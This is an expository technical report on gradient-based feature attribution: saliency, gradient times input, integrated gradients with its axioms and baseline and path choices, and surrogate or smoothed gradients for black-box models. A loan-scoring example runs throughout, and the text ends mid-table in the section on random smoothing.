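# Gradient-based feature attribution and its extension to black-box models through differentiable surrogates

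## What gradient attribution is and when a surrogate is needed

Gradient-based feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model. It measures how strongly each input influences the prediction by using the partial derivatives of the model's output with respect to its inputs. Some models have no useful derivative, and others run on a server that returns only predictions. In those cases, an analyst can fit a second, smooth model, called a surrogate, to the first model's predictions and differentiate the surrogate instead.

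In this report, a model is a function f that takes a list of d numbers, x = (x₁, …, x_d), called features, and returns one number. For a classifier with several classes, f is the score or probability of one class. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, uses nearly the same definition. It adds that f may be a deep neural network, a collection of decision trees or anything else that maps inputs to numbers. The definition does not require f to be differentiable. A feature attribution is a list of d numbers, one per feature, giving how much each feature influenced one prediction.

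### From weights to gradients

Linear models need no special method. Suppose a lender scores applicants by the formula

s = 2x₁ − x₂

where x₁ stands for income and x₂ for existing debt, both on a scale where 1 is a typical value. An applicant at (1, 1) scores 1. One more unit of income raises the score by 2, whoever the applicant is, and one more unit of debt lowers it by 1. The weights 2 and −1 therefore give the influence of each feature completely.

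The derivatives depend on the units of the inputs. If the lender recorded income in units a tenth of the size, the same applicant would have x₁ = 10 instead of 1 and the weight would be 0.2 instead of 2, but the same people would get loans. For this reason, Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz (2020) advise in *NeuralSens* putting inputs on a common scale before comparing derivatives.

Most models that people want explained are not linear. Levey's patent from the early 1990s, *Neural network having expert system functionality*, used loan scoring as its worked example and traced the difficulty of explaining a neural network to its hidden layers, the computing units between input and output. In a network without hidden layers, the weight on a connection gives the size and direction of an input's effect. Hidden layers can make the effect of income depend on debt, or reverse as income rises, so no single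 weight describes it.

The way round this is to look at one input at a time. The partial derivative ∂f/∂x₁ at a point a is the rate at which f changes as x₁ moves away from a while every other feature stays fixed. The gradient, ∇f(a), is the list of all d partial derivatives at a. The first-order Taylor expansion of f around a uses them to approximate the function nearby:

f(x) ≈ f(a) + ∂f/∂x₁(a) · (x₁ − a₁) + … + ∂f/∂x_d(a) · (x_d − a_d)

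The right-hand side is a linear model whose weights are the partial derivatives. The gradient therefore measures how sensitive a curved function is to each feature near one input, just as the weights of a linear function do everywhere.

For the lender's formula, the expansion is exact and the gradient is (2, −1) at every point. Suppose the lender now converts the score into a probability of approval with the logistic function, p = 1/(1 + e^−s), which maps any score to a value between 0 and 1. At (1, 1), the probability is 0.731 and its gradient is (0.393, −0.197). If income rises to 1.1, the Taylor approximation gives 0.770 and the true value is 0.769. If income rises to 3, the approximation gives 1.52, which is too large to be a probability, and the true value is 0.993. How far the approximation stays accurate depends on how sharply the function curves, which the gradient alone does not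 measure.

An explanation of this kind is local, meaning that it concerns one input and its surroundings. A global explanation describes the model over its whole range of inputs, for instance by ranking the features by their average effect. Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, point out that sensitivity to small changes explains the change in a prediction and not the prediction itself. The gradient (2, −1) gives the effect of changing the applicant's income or debt, but it does not divide the applicant's score of 1 into a part due to each. That division requires a baseline, which here is a reference applicant to compare with, and methods such as integrated gradients use one.

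### Origins

The underlying practice, sensitivity analysis, is older than machine learning. It studies how a model's inputs influence its output. It grew out of the statistical design of experiments and took shape in the 1970s and 1980s, when researchers had enough computing power to run models repeatedly. *Position Paper* (Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues, 2023) recounts this history and argues that most explanation methods in machine learning are sensitivity analysis under other names, developed largely without credit to the earlier field. For example, sensitivity analysts had long distinguished between local and global methods.

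Klimasauskas described an early way to measure how each input affects a neural network's output in *Neural Nets Tell Why*, a magazine article for programmers from the early 1990s. The method raises and lowers one input by the same small amount, recomputes the output each time, and divides the difference between the two outputs by the total change in the input. In the article's example, an imaginary credit network gave an applicant 0.3, where anything under 0.5 meant refusal. Raising income by ten per cent took the output to 0.60, and lowering it by ten per cent took the output to 0.15. Cutting expenses by ten per cent gave 0.40, and moving from renting to owning gave 0.31. Klimasauskas concluded that low income was the main reason for the refusal, but warned that the answer might be different for another applicant. The output is also not linear in income, since it rises by 0.30 in one direction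 and falls by only 0.15 in the other, and a single slope averages the two.

In the mid-1990s other researchers replaced these small nudges with exact derivatives, which they calculated by applying the chain rule through the network layer by layer. Pizarroso and colleagues call this the partial derivatives method and define the sensitivity of output k to input i as ∂y_k/∂x_i, evaluated at one sample of the data. Terminology was still unsettled, and *Visualization of Neural Networks Using Saliency Maps* (Mørch, Kjems and colleagues, 1995) used "saliency map", in work on brain scans, for a map of how much the network's training error changed when an input was removed. Today the phrase usually means a picture of the output's gradient.

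The paper that turned the idea into a general method for classifiers is Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, which appeared in a journal in 2010. For a classifier with two classes, let p(x) be the probability that the model assigns to the positive class. The explanation vector of an input x₀ is

η(x₀) = ∇p(x) at x = x₀

The sign of each entry shows whether the probability rises or falls as that feature increases, and the absolute value shows how strongly. For several classes, the gradient used was that of the probability that x₀ does *not* belong to its assigned class. This reverses the signs, so a positive entry means that raising the feature makes the assigned class less probable.

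The first example from Baehrens and colleagues shows why a local account can differ from a global one. The positive class fills a right-angled triangle in a plane with two features. Both features matter equally over the whole data set, as a global method correctly reports. However, only one feature decides the class along either of the two short sides, while both do along the hypotenuse. Given Klimasauskas's work on a credit application almost twenty years earlier, Baehrens and colleagues overstated their case in saying that decision trees were the only existing method able to explain single decisions. Their contribution was to define such explanations in terms of class probability and to show how to apply the definition to classifiers that provide no probability.

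Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied gradient attribution to large image networks and noted that Baehrens and colleagues had used a similar technique. Their network was trained on 1.2 million images to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. In a linear model, the size of a weight indicates the importance of its pixel. For a deep network, they used the gradient of the class score instead of the weights. One backward pass through the network gives the derivative for every pixel. They took the largest absolute value across each pixel's colour channels and displayed the result as an image.

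They tested whether the bright pixels lay on the object by using the maps to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 public challenge. With five guesses allowed per image, the error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner. Unlike the winning entry, their network was trained only on class labels, not on object locations. This is decent evidence that the gradient carries information about location, although a separate step that grouped pixels by colour also helped locate the objects.

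### Models without a usable gradient

Everything so far assumes a smooth function, which a nearest-neighbour rule is not. It assigns an input to the most common class among, say, the four closest training examples. As the input moves, the output stays the same until another example replaces one of those four, and then it may jump. A decision tree behaves similarly. It applies a series of tests such as "is income above 0.8?" and returns one fixed value for all inputs with the same results. In both cases the derivative is zero almost everywhere and does not exist at the jumps. A gradient of zeros is correct but useless as an explanation, since the features do affect the outcome.

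The loan model has the same problem if the lender publishes only decisions. Suppose the lender approves an applicant when 2x₁ − x₂ is above zero and refuses otherwise. The applicant at (1, 1) is approved, and changing income or debt by 0.1 in either direction doesn't change that, so Klimasauskas's recipe returns zero for both features. The decision changes only when income alone falls to 0.5 or debt alone rises to 2.

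Even when a derivative exists, it can mislead. A support vector machine classifies an input by a weighted sum of its similarities to training examples. The usual similarity measure decreases with distance, so the sum returns towards a neutral value for inputs far from all the data. Baehrens and colleagues illustrated this in one dimension with one cluster of examples per class, and found that the slope of the function points in the wrong direction beyond the clusters. The function separates the classes well enough, but its value is not a probability, and its slope there results from similarity decreasing with distance.

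Lack of access can also prevent gradient attribution. A black-box model is one whose internals are unavailable or have no useful derivative. Someone with only query access can submit inputs and read outputs, but cannot apply the chain rule through the model, even if the model is differentiable. A label-only classifier provides even less information, because each query returns only the predicted class, without a score or probability.

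In each case, the remedy is to query the model at many inputs, fit a smooth surrogate to its outputs, and take the surrogate's gradient at the input in question. Baehrens and colleagues used a Parzen window, which averages the labels of nearby points, as the surrogate for a nearest-neighbour classifier of iris flowers and for a support vector machine that distinguished handwritten twos from eights. They observed that data for the fit is in principle unlimited, because the model can label any number of new inputs. The method also works on scientific simulations. *NNVA* (2019) describes a neural network fitted to a simulation of yeast cells with 35 input parameters. Back-propagation, which applies the chain rule layer by layer, then gives the network's sensitivity to each parameter. Sensitivity is measured as the squared derivative, so it ranks the parameters by the strength of their effect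 but discards the direction.

The word "surrogate" has two uses in this literature. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2026) separates an emulator, which reproduces a simulation's outputs with less computation, from a simplified model that a person can read. LIME, which fits a small linear model around one input, produces the readable kind. A surrogate used to supply derivatives need not be readable, but it must be smooth and must follow the original closely enough for its slopes to be informative about the original's. This second requirement is the weak point of the approach, because the gradient is strictly that of the surrogate.

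### Four situations

Which procedure to use depends on what the analyst can see.

| What is available | The loan model in that situation | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| A differentiable model, with its internals | The formula for p is on the table | Compute the gradient directly, with no surrogate |
| Scores or probabilities, by query | A website returns 0.731 for the applicant at (1, 1) | Estimate the slope from nearby scores by random smoothing or a local linear fit, or fit a Gaussian process, which also reports its own uncertainty |
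| Labels only, by query | The website returns "approve" | Fit a kernel smoother or a Gaussian process classifier to many labels, then differentiate it |
| A known structure with jumps | The lender hands over a decision tree | Use the known positions of the jumps, for example by softening each one before differentiating |

In the first situation, a surrogate could only add error. Baehrens and colleagues note that a gradient taken directly from the model follows it precisely by definition, even where the model is wrong about the world. The fourth situation differs from the third in that anyone with access to the tree can read the location of every jump from it, rather than searching with queries.

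Labels are less precise than scores, and they also hide the length of the score's gradient. Two classifiers that agree on every label receive the same explanation from a surrogate fitted to those labels, as Baehrens and colleagues also point out. A second lender who used the score 20x₁ − 10x₂ would approve and refuse the same applicants as the first, though the gradient of that score is ten times as long. From the decisions alone, an analyst can hope to learn that income counts for the applicant and debt against, and that a unit of income weighs twice as much as a unit of debt, but cannot learn which of the two scores the lender uses, however many queries they make.

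## Computing and reading gradients of a differentiable model

An analyst with access to a differentiable model's internals can calculate the gradient exactly by choosing an output, running the model forwards, and then applying the chain rule backwards.

For a classifier, the analyst normally picks the class that the model predicted and differentiates either its probability or the raw score from which the model computes it. The forward pass runs the input through the model and stores every intermediate value. The backward pass, called backpropagation, starts at the chosen output and multiplies the derivatives of successive steps until it reaches the input, adding the results wherever a feature affects the output by more than one route. Training a neural network uses the same procedure, but differentiates an error with respect to the weights and then changes them. Here the weights stay fixed,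 and the derivatives are with respect to the features.

For the lender's applicant at (1, 1), the forward pass gives the score s = 1 and the probability p = 0.731. The backward pass starts with the derivative of the logistic function, p(1 − p) = 0.1966, and multiplies it by the derivatives of s with respect to the two inputs, which are 2 and −1. This gives the gradient (0.393, −0.197).

One backward pass yields every partial derivative, so the amount of computation hardly depends on the number of features. Klimasauskas's method of nudging the features instead runs the model twice for each one.

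### Sign, size and gradient times input

The sign of a feature's gradient gives the direction the output moves when the feature rises slightly. Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022), in *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, formalized this as a condition on attribution scores. Within some distance of each input, raising a feature with a positive score must raise the output and lowering it must lower the output, with the reverse for a negative score. The gradient meets this condition for any differentiable classifier, and they proved that any other method with equally strong guarantees must agree with the gradient in sign. However, the condition sets no minimum distance, so it may hold only for changes too small to matter.

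The sign of a gradient shows how the output would change if the feature's value increased, which is easy to mistake for the effect of its present value. *Do Segmentation Models Understand Vascular Structure?* (2025) computes the signed gradient for each voxel (three-dimensional pixel) of a medical scan, and treats a negative value as the voxel pushing the model towards "background" and away from "vessel". Strictly, a negative gradient means that *brightening* the voxel would lower the vessel score. If the voxel is dark, its darkness may be part of why the model predicts a vessel.

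The absolute gradient drops the sign and measures only how strongly the output responds. It suits images, where a viewer mostly wants to know which regions matter, and Simonyan and colleagues used it for that reason. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also takes absolute values and then normalises each map. After normalisation, the map of a prediction that barely responds to anything can look as vivid as the map of one that responds strongly. For the lender's applicant, the absolute gradient correctly ranks income above debt but omits that debt counts against approval.

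Gradient times input multiplies each partial derivative by the feature's value, giving x_i · ∂f/∂x_i. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) traces it to linear models, where practitioners multiply each weight by its feature's value to see what the feature added to the score. An applicant at (5, 1) has a score of 9, and the products are 5 × 2 = 10 for income and 1 × (−1) = −1 for debt. A unit of income still changes the score twice as much as a unit of debt, but this applicant's income added ten times as much as the debt subtracted.

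The products add up to 9 because the score is linear and has no constant term. On the probability scale at (1, 1), they are 0.393 and −0.197. Their sum, 0.197, equals neither the probability, 0.731, nor its increase of 0.231 from the probability at (0, 0). *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) reports that the normalised gap between the summed attributions and the output is 1.01 for gradient times input and 6.59 for the gradient alone, so multiplying by the input narrows the gap but does not close it. The product is also zero for any feature whose value is zero, which amounts to implicitly comparing every feature with zero.

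### Saturation and the choice of output

At (5, 1) the probability of approval is 0.99988 and p(1 − p) is 0.000123. The gradient is about 1,600 times shorter than at (1, 1), although the high income is clearly what makes the probability so high. The output has saturated, meaning it has levelled off, so its gradient is near zero even though the features matter. The log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), do not level off, because in this model they equal the score s, whose gradient is the same everywhere.

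| Applicant | Probability | Gradient of the probability | Gradient of the log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.731 | (0.393, −0.197) | (2, −1) |
| (5, 1) | 0.99988 | (0.00025, −0.00012) | (2, −1) |

Both columns are correct, but they measure different things. For the applicant at (5, 1), the probability gradient shows that a little more income would barely change the chance of approval, while the log-odds gradient shows which features count in the applicant's favour. The ratio of the income derivative to the debt derivative is 2 to −1 in every cell, because the logistic function multiplies both by the same factor. With a single score, saturation therefore doesn't change the ranking of features within one prediction. It does distort comparisons between applicants and averages over them, because confident predictions then count for almost nothing.

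Methods that remove features instead of differentiating have the same difficulty. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) gives the example of a text in which two cues support the prediction. Removing one cue lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8, but the probability falls only from 0.989 to 0.943. The paper's remedy is to explain the log-odds, which anyone can calculate from the probability alone. A probability of exactly 0 or 1 has infinite log-odds, so the calculation must cap extreme values. In the paper, thresholds from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³ produced identical rankings of words.

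The choice is harder with more than two classes. Such a network typically computes a raw score z_i, called a logit, for each class and converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, y_c = e^(z_c) / Σ e^(z_i). Many analysts differentiate the logit of the predicted class. Lerma and Lucas (2023) showed in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* why this can mislead. Adding the same quantity to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, even if that quantity depends on the input. Suppose one network gives "approve" the logit 2x₁ − x₂ and "refuse" the logit 0, while another gives "approve" 2x₁ + 2x₂ and "refuse" 3x₂. The difference between the logits is 2x₁ − x₂ in both, so both networks produce the same probabilities for every applicant. Yet the gradient of the "approve" logit is (2, −1) in the first network and (2, 2) in the second,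 where debt (x₂) appears to help. The usual training objective depends only on the probabilities, so it has the same value for both networks.

Differentiating the softmax removes the ambiguity. The formula that Lerma and Lucas derived can be rearranged as

∇y_c = y_c · Σ y_i (∇z_c − ∇z_i)

where the sum runs over the classes. The probability gradient therefore contrasts the chosen class with its rivals, and any quantity common to all the logits cancels. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves the same identity for Grad-CAM, which builds heatmaps from gradients at an inner layer of an image network. A map made from one logit may highlight an object that belongs to another class, and the subtraction removes it. The drawback is that the products y_c · y_i vanish as y_c approaches 1. Dividing the formula by y_c(1 − y_c) turns it into the gradient of the log-odds of class c against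 all other classes, which keeps the contrast and does not shrink merely because the softmax has levelled off.

Papers differ on whether to take the gradient of the logit or the probability. *GAUGE* (2026), a method for classification from incomplete data of several kinds, uses the predicted class's logit because the gradient of the log-probability vanishes for confident predictions. In the loan model, for example, the log-probability at (5, 1) has almost the same tiny gradient as the probability. Lerma and Lucas generally favour probabilities, but accept logits for methods prone to vanishing gradients. For a plain gradient, the log-odds seem a better default than either, since they avoid both problems.

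### A zero gradient at the centre of a class

A gradient may also vanish because the input lies at a peak. Baehrens and colleagues described data in three clusters side by side, with one class in the middle cluster and the other in the two outer clusters. Only the horizontal feature matters. The probability of the middle class peaks at the centre of its cluster, so both partial derivatives are zero there. The log-odds peak at the same point, so using their gradient instead doesn't help.

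Baehrens and colleagues proposed using second derivatives instead. Let q be the probability that the input does *not* belong to its assigned class. The gradient of q points in the direction in which a small step ε raises q fastest. The Taylor expansion to second order is

q(a + ε) ≈ q(a) + ∇q(a) · ε + ½ εᵀHε

where H, the Hessian, is the d × d table of second derivatives at a. When ∇q(a) is zero, the best direction is the one that makes εᵀHε largest for a step of fixed length. That direction is the leading eigenvector of H, meaning the one with the largest eigenvalue. An eigenvector is a direction that H stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the amount of stretching.

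For example, the function q = 1 − e^(−x₁²) ignores x₂. At (0, 0) its gradient is (0, 0), and its only non-zero second derivative is ∂²q/∂x₁² = 2. The Hessian therefore has eigenvalues 2 and 0, and its leading eigenvector is (1, 0), which shows that x₁ matters and x₂ does not. The eigenvector gives a direction but no sign, so (−1, 0) is an equally good answer, because at a peak a step either way leads out of the class.

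Using second derivatives fails where the function is flat, because they are zero there too. It therefore does not work for the lender who publishes only decisions. It also does not work for the logits of many modern networks. Networks built from linear layers and ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, have piecewise linear logits, so the second derivatives are zero wherever they exist.

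It is debatable whether a zero derivative at a peak is a fault. Potyka and colleagues grant that it may mislead, since the feature can matter a short distance away. But they argue that a smooth model also has small derivatives close to the peak, so zero is roughly right for the surrounding area, and that averaging slopes over a wider region can suggest a steady trend where there is none. Their defence is sound for questions about small changes, but not for questions about why the model gave this input a higher output than another.

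### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues illustrated that second kind of question with a one-feature network, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although moving from 0 to 2 raises the output by 1. To credit the feature with that rise, a method has to take into account the interval from 0 to 1, where the output increases.

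Integrated gradients does this by following a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x. Write the points on the line as γ(t) = x′ + t(x − x′), with t running from 0 to 1. By the chain rule, the output changes along the line at the rate

d/dt f(γ(t)) = Σ (x_i − x_i′) · ∂f/∂x_i(γ(t))

Integrating the left-hand side from 0 to 1 gives f(x) − f(x′), which is the fundamental theorem of line integrals. The right-hand side splits into one term per feature, and that term is the feature's attribution:

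IG_i = (x_i − x_i′) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

The attributions therefore add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline, a property called completeness. The integral is the average slope along the line. *Explainable Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Butler, Feng and Djurić, 2024) describes it as the counterpart of a weight in a linear model, where the formula reduces to w_i(x_i − x_i′). In the ReLU example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so the average is ½, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives the missing 1.

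For the applicant at (5, 1), the baseline is (0, 0), where the probability is 0.5. The score along the line from the baseline to the applicant is 9t, and the average of p(1 − p) is (0.99988 − 0.5)/9 = 0.0555. Income contributes 5 × 2 × 0.0555 = 0.555 and debt contributes 1 × (−1) × 0.0555 = −0.056. Up to rounding, these sum to 0.500, the full rise in probability. Gradient times input at the same point attributes 0.0012 to income.

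Saturation is thus a much weaker reason to avoid the probability scale when the gradient is averaged along a path. *IG-Lens* (2026) uses such an average, with the softmax inside the integral, to divide a change in a language model's output probability exactly among the model's layers. Contributions to logits can't be converted into contributions to the probability, because the softmax is too strongly curved. Lerma and Lucas also recommend probabilities for methods that integrate along a path.

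In the original paper, Sundararajan and colleagues required the function to be continuous and differentiable almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, pointed out that this is not enough for the theorem to hold. The function max(x₁, x₂) meets the requirement, but its partial derivatives do not exist anywhere on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so there is nothing to integrate. They proved that completeness holds if the function's steepness is bounded and the function is differentiable at almost every point *of the path*.

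In practice, a computer replaces the integral with an average over evenly spaced points. For the applicant above, 20 points, starting one step from the baseline, give a total of 0.444 and 100 points give 0.489, against a true value of 0.500. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to come within 5 per cent, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They advised adding points until the total matches the true value. This check detects only numerical error, since the exact attributions from any baseline pass it.

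Their applications give some evidence that the method finds real faults in networks. In a network that predicted the activity of molecules, several atoms received identical attributions despite different neighbours, which led them to a defect in the network's design. In a network that sorted questions by type of answer, the name "charles" acted as a cue for a yes-or-no question. The comparison with gradient times input on photographs is weaker evidence, because they judged by eye which maps looked better.

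### The axioms and the uniqueness result

Sundararajan and colleagues justified the method by axioms, meaning properties that any good attribution should have. They had found that tests which alter pixels and watch the score could not separate a bad attribution method from a bad model or from the effect of unnatural images. Besides completeness, their axioms are:

- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature receives a non-zero attribution. The plain gradient fails this in the ReLU example.
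- Implementation invariance: two models that agree on every input receive the same attributions, however their designers built them. Gradients satisfy this. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass finite differences backwards through a network, do not, because the chain rule fails for finite differences.
- Dummy: a feature that never affects the output receives zero.
- Linearity: the attributions for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their attributions.
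- Symmetry: if swapping two features never changes the output, and the two have equal values at the input and equal values at the baseline, they receive equal attributions.

The 2017 paper claimed that integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies these properties. It argued first that only path methods, which integrate the gradient along a path from baseline to input, satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance, and second that only the straight-line path also preserves symmetry. Both steps turned out to be faulty.

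The claim about path methods came from the economics of cost sharing, where participants divide the bill for a joint project. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, noted that in that setting the cost never falls when someone demands more, and nobody pays a negative share. A neural network's output can fall as a feature rises, so negative attributions must be allowed. Allowing them also admits paths on which a feature overshoots its final value and comes back. The theorem does not cover such paths, which satisfy the four axioms but can assign negative attributions even when the function only rises.

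Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the result by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no attribution be negative if the output never falls as features move from the baseline towards the input. The methods that satisfy this axiom along with completeness, linearity and dummy are exactly the weighted averages of *monotone* path methods, in which each feature moves in one direction only. They proved this for smooth models and extended it to networks with ReLU and max units, provided that almost all the paths avoid running along the kinks.

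Symmetry constrains the path only when two features start at equal values and end at equal values. Lerma and Lucas constructed a rule that takes the straight line in those cases and a curve in all others. They called it artificial and saw no reason to use it, but it shows that integrated gradients is not the only path method that preserves symmetry. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) restored uniqueness by also requiring that attributions stay the same when a feature and its baseline are converted to another scale, as from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Rescaling can make every feature run from 0 to 1, and symmetry then forces them all to move together. Integrated gradients is therefore the only method that uses a single monotone path, preserves symmetry and is unaffected by such changes of scale.

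The restriction to a single path matters because the Shapley value, which averages over many paths, one for each order in which the features could switch from baseline to input, also preserves symmetry. Sundararajan and colleagues compared the two methods on min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated gradients assigns the whole change of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value along the straight line from baseline to input, while the Shapley value assigns ½ to each feature. They conceded that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective.

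Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also found conditions that do not involve paths. One set consists of completeness, linearity, dummy and monotonicity. Under this monotonicity axiom, if one feature's slope is nowhere greater than another's, its attribution per unit of change cannot be greater either. Integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies all four axioms for smooth functions, and for ReLU networks the result also requires non-decreasing positivity. The Shapley value can give very different attributions. For the function x₁¹⁰⁰ · x₂ with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives x₁ a share of 100/101, in proportion to its exponent, while the Shapley value gives it half. These theorems reduce the choice of method to a choice between axioms, but they all assume that the baseline has already been chosen.

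### Choosing the baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues advised picking a baseline where the prediction is near zero and the input carries no signal, such as a black image or, for text, a vector of zeros. *WOMBAT* (2026), a benchmark of molecules with known patterns, follows this advice and justifies its all-zero baseline by pointing out that all its networks predict "no pattern" for that input.

However, more than one applicant can have a neutral prediction. In the loan model, every applicant with x₂ = 2x₁ has a probability of exactly 0.5. Two examples are the applicant with no income and no debt, and (1.4, 2.8), the borderline applicant closest to (5, 1). The typical applicant at (1, 1) is a third reasonable comparison.

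| Baseline | Probability there | Income | Debt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), no income or debt | 0.500 | 0.555 | −0.056 | 0.500 |
| (1.4, 2.8), nearest borderline case | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.100 | 0.500 |
| (1, 1), typical applicant | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0 | 0.269 |

The same debt of 1 counts against the applicant when compared with no debt, in favour when compared with a debt of 2.8, and not at all when compared with the typical amount, which is also 1. All three rows are correct because each uses a different baseline. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) rightly concludes that an explicit baseline makes clear what question is being asked. For a weather model, it suggests comparing with the average for that day of the year, a reference forecast or another run of the same forecast. It warns against using the overall mean of all variables, which may be a state that never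 occurs.

The last row also shows that a feature equal to its baseline value always receives zero attribution. Lundstrom and colleagues gave the example of a photograph of a blackbird with a black image as the baseline, where the bird's black pixels cannot receive any attribution.

In some fields, the question suggests which baseline to use. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025), which studies microscope slides of tissue, explains a slide with a tumour by using patches from tumour-free slides as the baseline, so the attributions reflect the differences between the two. It rejects a vector of zeros, which may lie outside the training data, and the mean of the data, which leans towards the more common class. Another approach averages the attributions over many baselines drawn from the data. Lundstrom and colleagues showed that completeness then holds relative to the average prediction over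 those baselines. Averaging makes the result less dependent on one arbitrary input, but it can also hide disagreement between baselines. For example, averaging the first two rows gives debt 0.022, which is a poor answer to either row's question.

In experiments on images, the choice of baseline had a large effect. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) scored attributions for 500 photographs by restoring and deleting pixels in order of importance, where a higher score is better. Ordinary integrated gradients scored 0.156 with an all-zero image as the baseline, 0.272 with an image of the mean colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the input. The paper's own variant ranged only from 0.314 to 0.345. The ranking of methods still depended on the baseline, because another method, Guided Integrated Gradients, came first with the mean colour.

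Scores like these cannot identify the right baseline, because the test itself needs a baseline to replace the deleted pixels. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves that even for linear models, the choice of replacement determines which attribution method performs best. Integrated gradients and gradient times input are among the optimal methods under deletion when the replacement is zeros, but other methods are optimal when it is random noise.

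*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) aims to avoid choosing a baseline input by using a reference prediction that gives every class equal probability. The method sets intermediate predictions between the model's actual prediction and this reference. It then moves the input in small steps so that the model's predictions follow this series, and integrates the gradient of the logit along the input's path. On six image networks, it improved most clearly on one measure and was only competitive on the others.

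If the method were applied to the loan model without the terms that smooth images, every step would run parallel to (2, −1), and the route from (5, 1) would head towards (1.4, 2.8). The method therefore selects the second row of the table, where debt counts in the applicant's favour. It still has a baseline input, which it finds by a rule that favours short steps, and the length of a step depends on the units of the features. Completeness holds relative to the end of the route, where the prediction may not have reached neutral.

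### Choosing the path

Even with the baseline fixed at (0, 0), the path to (5, 1) affects how the 0.500 rise in probability is divided between income and debt. If income changes first, the probability rises almost to 1, and adding the debt then lowers it by only 0.0001. If debt changes first, it lowers the probability by 0.231, and income then adds 0.731. The straight-line path attributes −0.056 to debt, and the Shapley value, which averages the two orders, attributes −0.116. On the log-odds scale, every path attributes 10 to income and −1 to debt, because their effects add. Paths disagree only when the effect of one feature depends on another.

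Most recent work on paths aims to reduce noise in the attributions. A straight line from a black image to a photograph passes through dim, unnatural images where the gradient can be erratic, and this makes the attributions noisy. SmoothGrad reduces noise by averaging gradients over randomly perturbed inputs, while other methods change the path. Guided Integrated Gradients moves the features with small derivatives first. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) replaces the straight line with the shortest path under a distance defined by the model, which requires an optimisation for each image.

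*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) treats attribution as dividing each small change in output along the path among the features, using weights that are never negative and sum to one. One existing method of this kind uses weights proportional to the squared derivatives. In the loan model the squares are in the ratio 4 to 1, so income would receive 0.400 and debt 0.100 even from the baseline (0, 0). Debt's share is positive, although debt moved the output in the opposite direction from income, because squaring removes the derivative's sign.

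Attributions also lose linearity when the integration path adapts to the model. Two models will generally have different paths, so the attributions for their sum need not equal the sum of their attributions. The uniqueness theorems then no longer apply. Unless noise is a serious problem, an analyst has good reason to keep the straight-line path and focus on choosing a baseline that matches the question.

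## Estimating gradients from queries: random smoothing and local linear fits

An analyst who can only query a model can estimate a slope most simply with a finite difference, the change in output divided by a small step h in one feature. Suppose a website returns the lender's probability of approval. Raising the income of the applicant at (1, 1) by 0.1 moves the probability from 0.73106 to 0.76852. This gives a slope of 0.375, while the exact derivative is 0.393. *MAFT* (2024), which presents a method for finding unfair decisions in black-box models, notes that this error is proportional to h for a smooth function. Stepping in both directions, as Klimasauskas did, cancels the leading part of the error and gives 0.393.

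Very small steps bring a different problem, because they may not change the website's answer. If the website rounds to three decimals, raising income by 0.001 leaves the displayed probability at 0.731, so the estimated slope is zero. If it returns only "approve", every small step gives a slope of zero. The analyst has to spread the queries far enough for the answer to change, and then needs a rule for combining answers from many distances and directions.

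### The smoothed model

Random smoothing replaces the model f with its average output over noisy copies of the input:

f_σ(x) = E[f(x + σz)]

Here z is a list of d independent draws from the standard normal distribution, E denotes the average over those draws, and σ is the noise scale, which sets the width of the neighbourhood. The smoothed model f_σ is the surrogate, and it has a gradient everywhere, even if f jumps.

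Take the lender who publishes only decisions, and count an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0. The lender approves whenever 2x₁ − x₂ is above zero. Adding noise to both features makes 2x₁ − x₂ vary normally around its original value with standard deviation σ√5, so

f_σ(x) = Φ((2x₁ − x₂)/(σ√5))

where Φ(u) is the probability that a standard normal draw is below u. The gradient of this function at (1, 1) is (2, −1) multiplied by a positive number that depends on σ.

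| Noise scale σ | Share of noisy copies approved | Gradient of the smoothed decision at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.999996 | (0.00016, −0.00008) |
| 0.5 | 0.814 | (0.478, −0.239) |
| 2 | 0.588 | (0.174, −0.087) |

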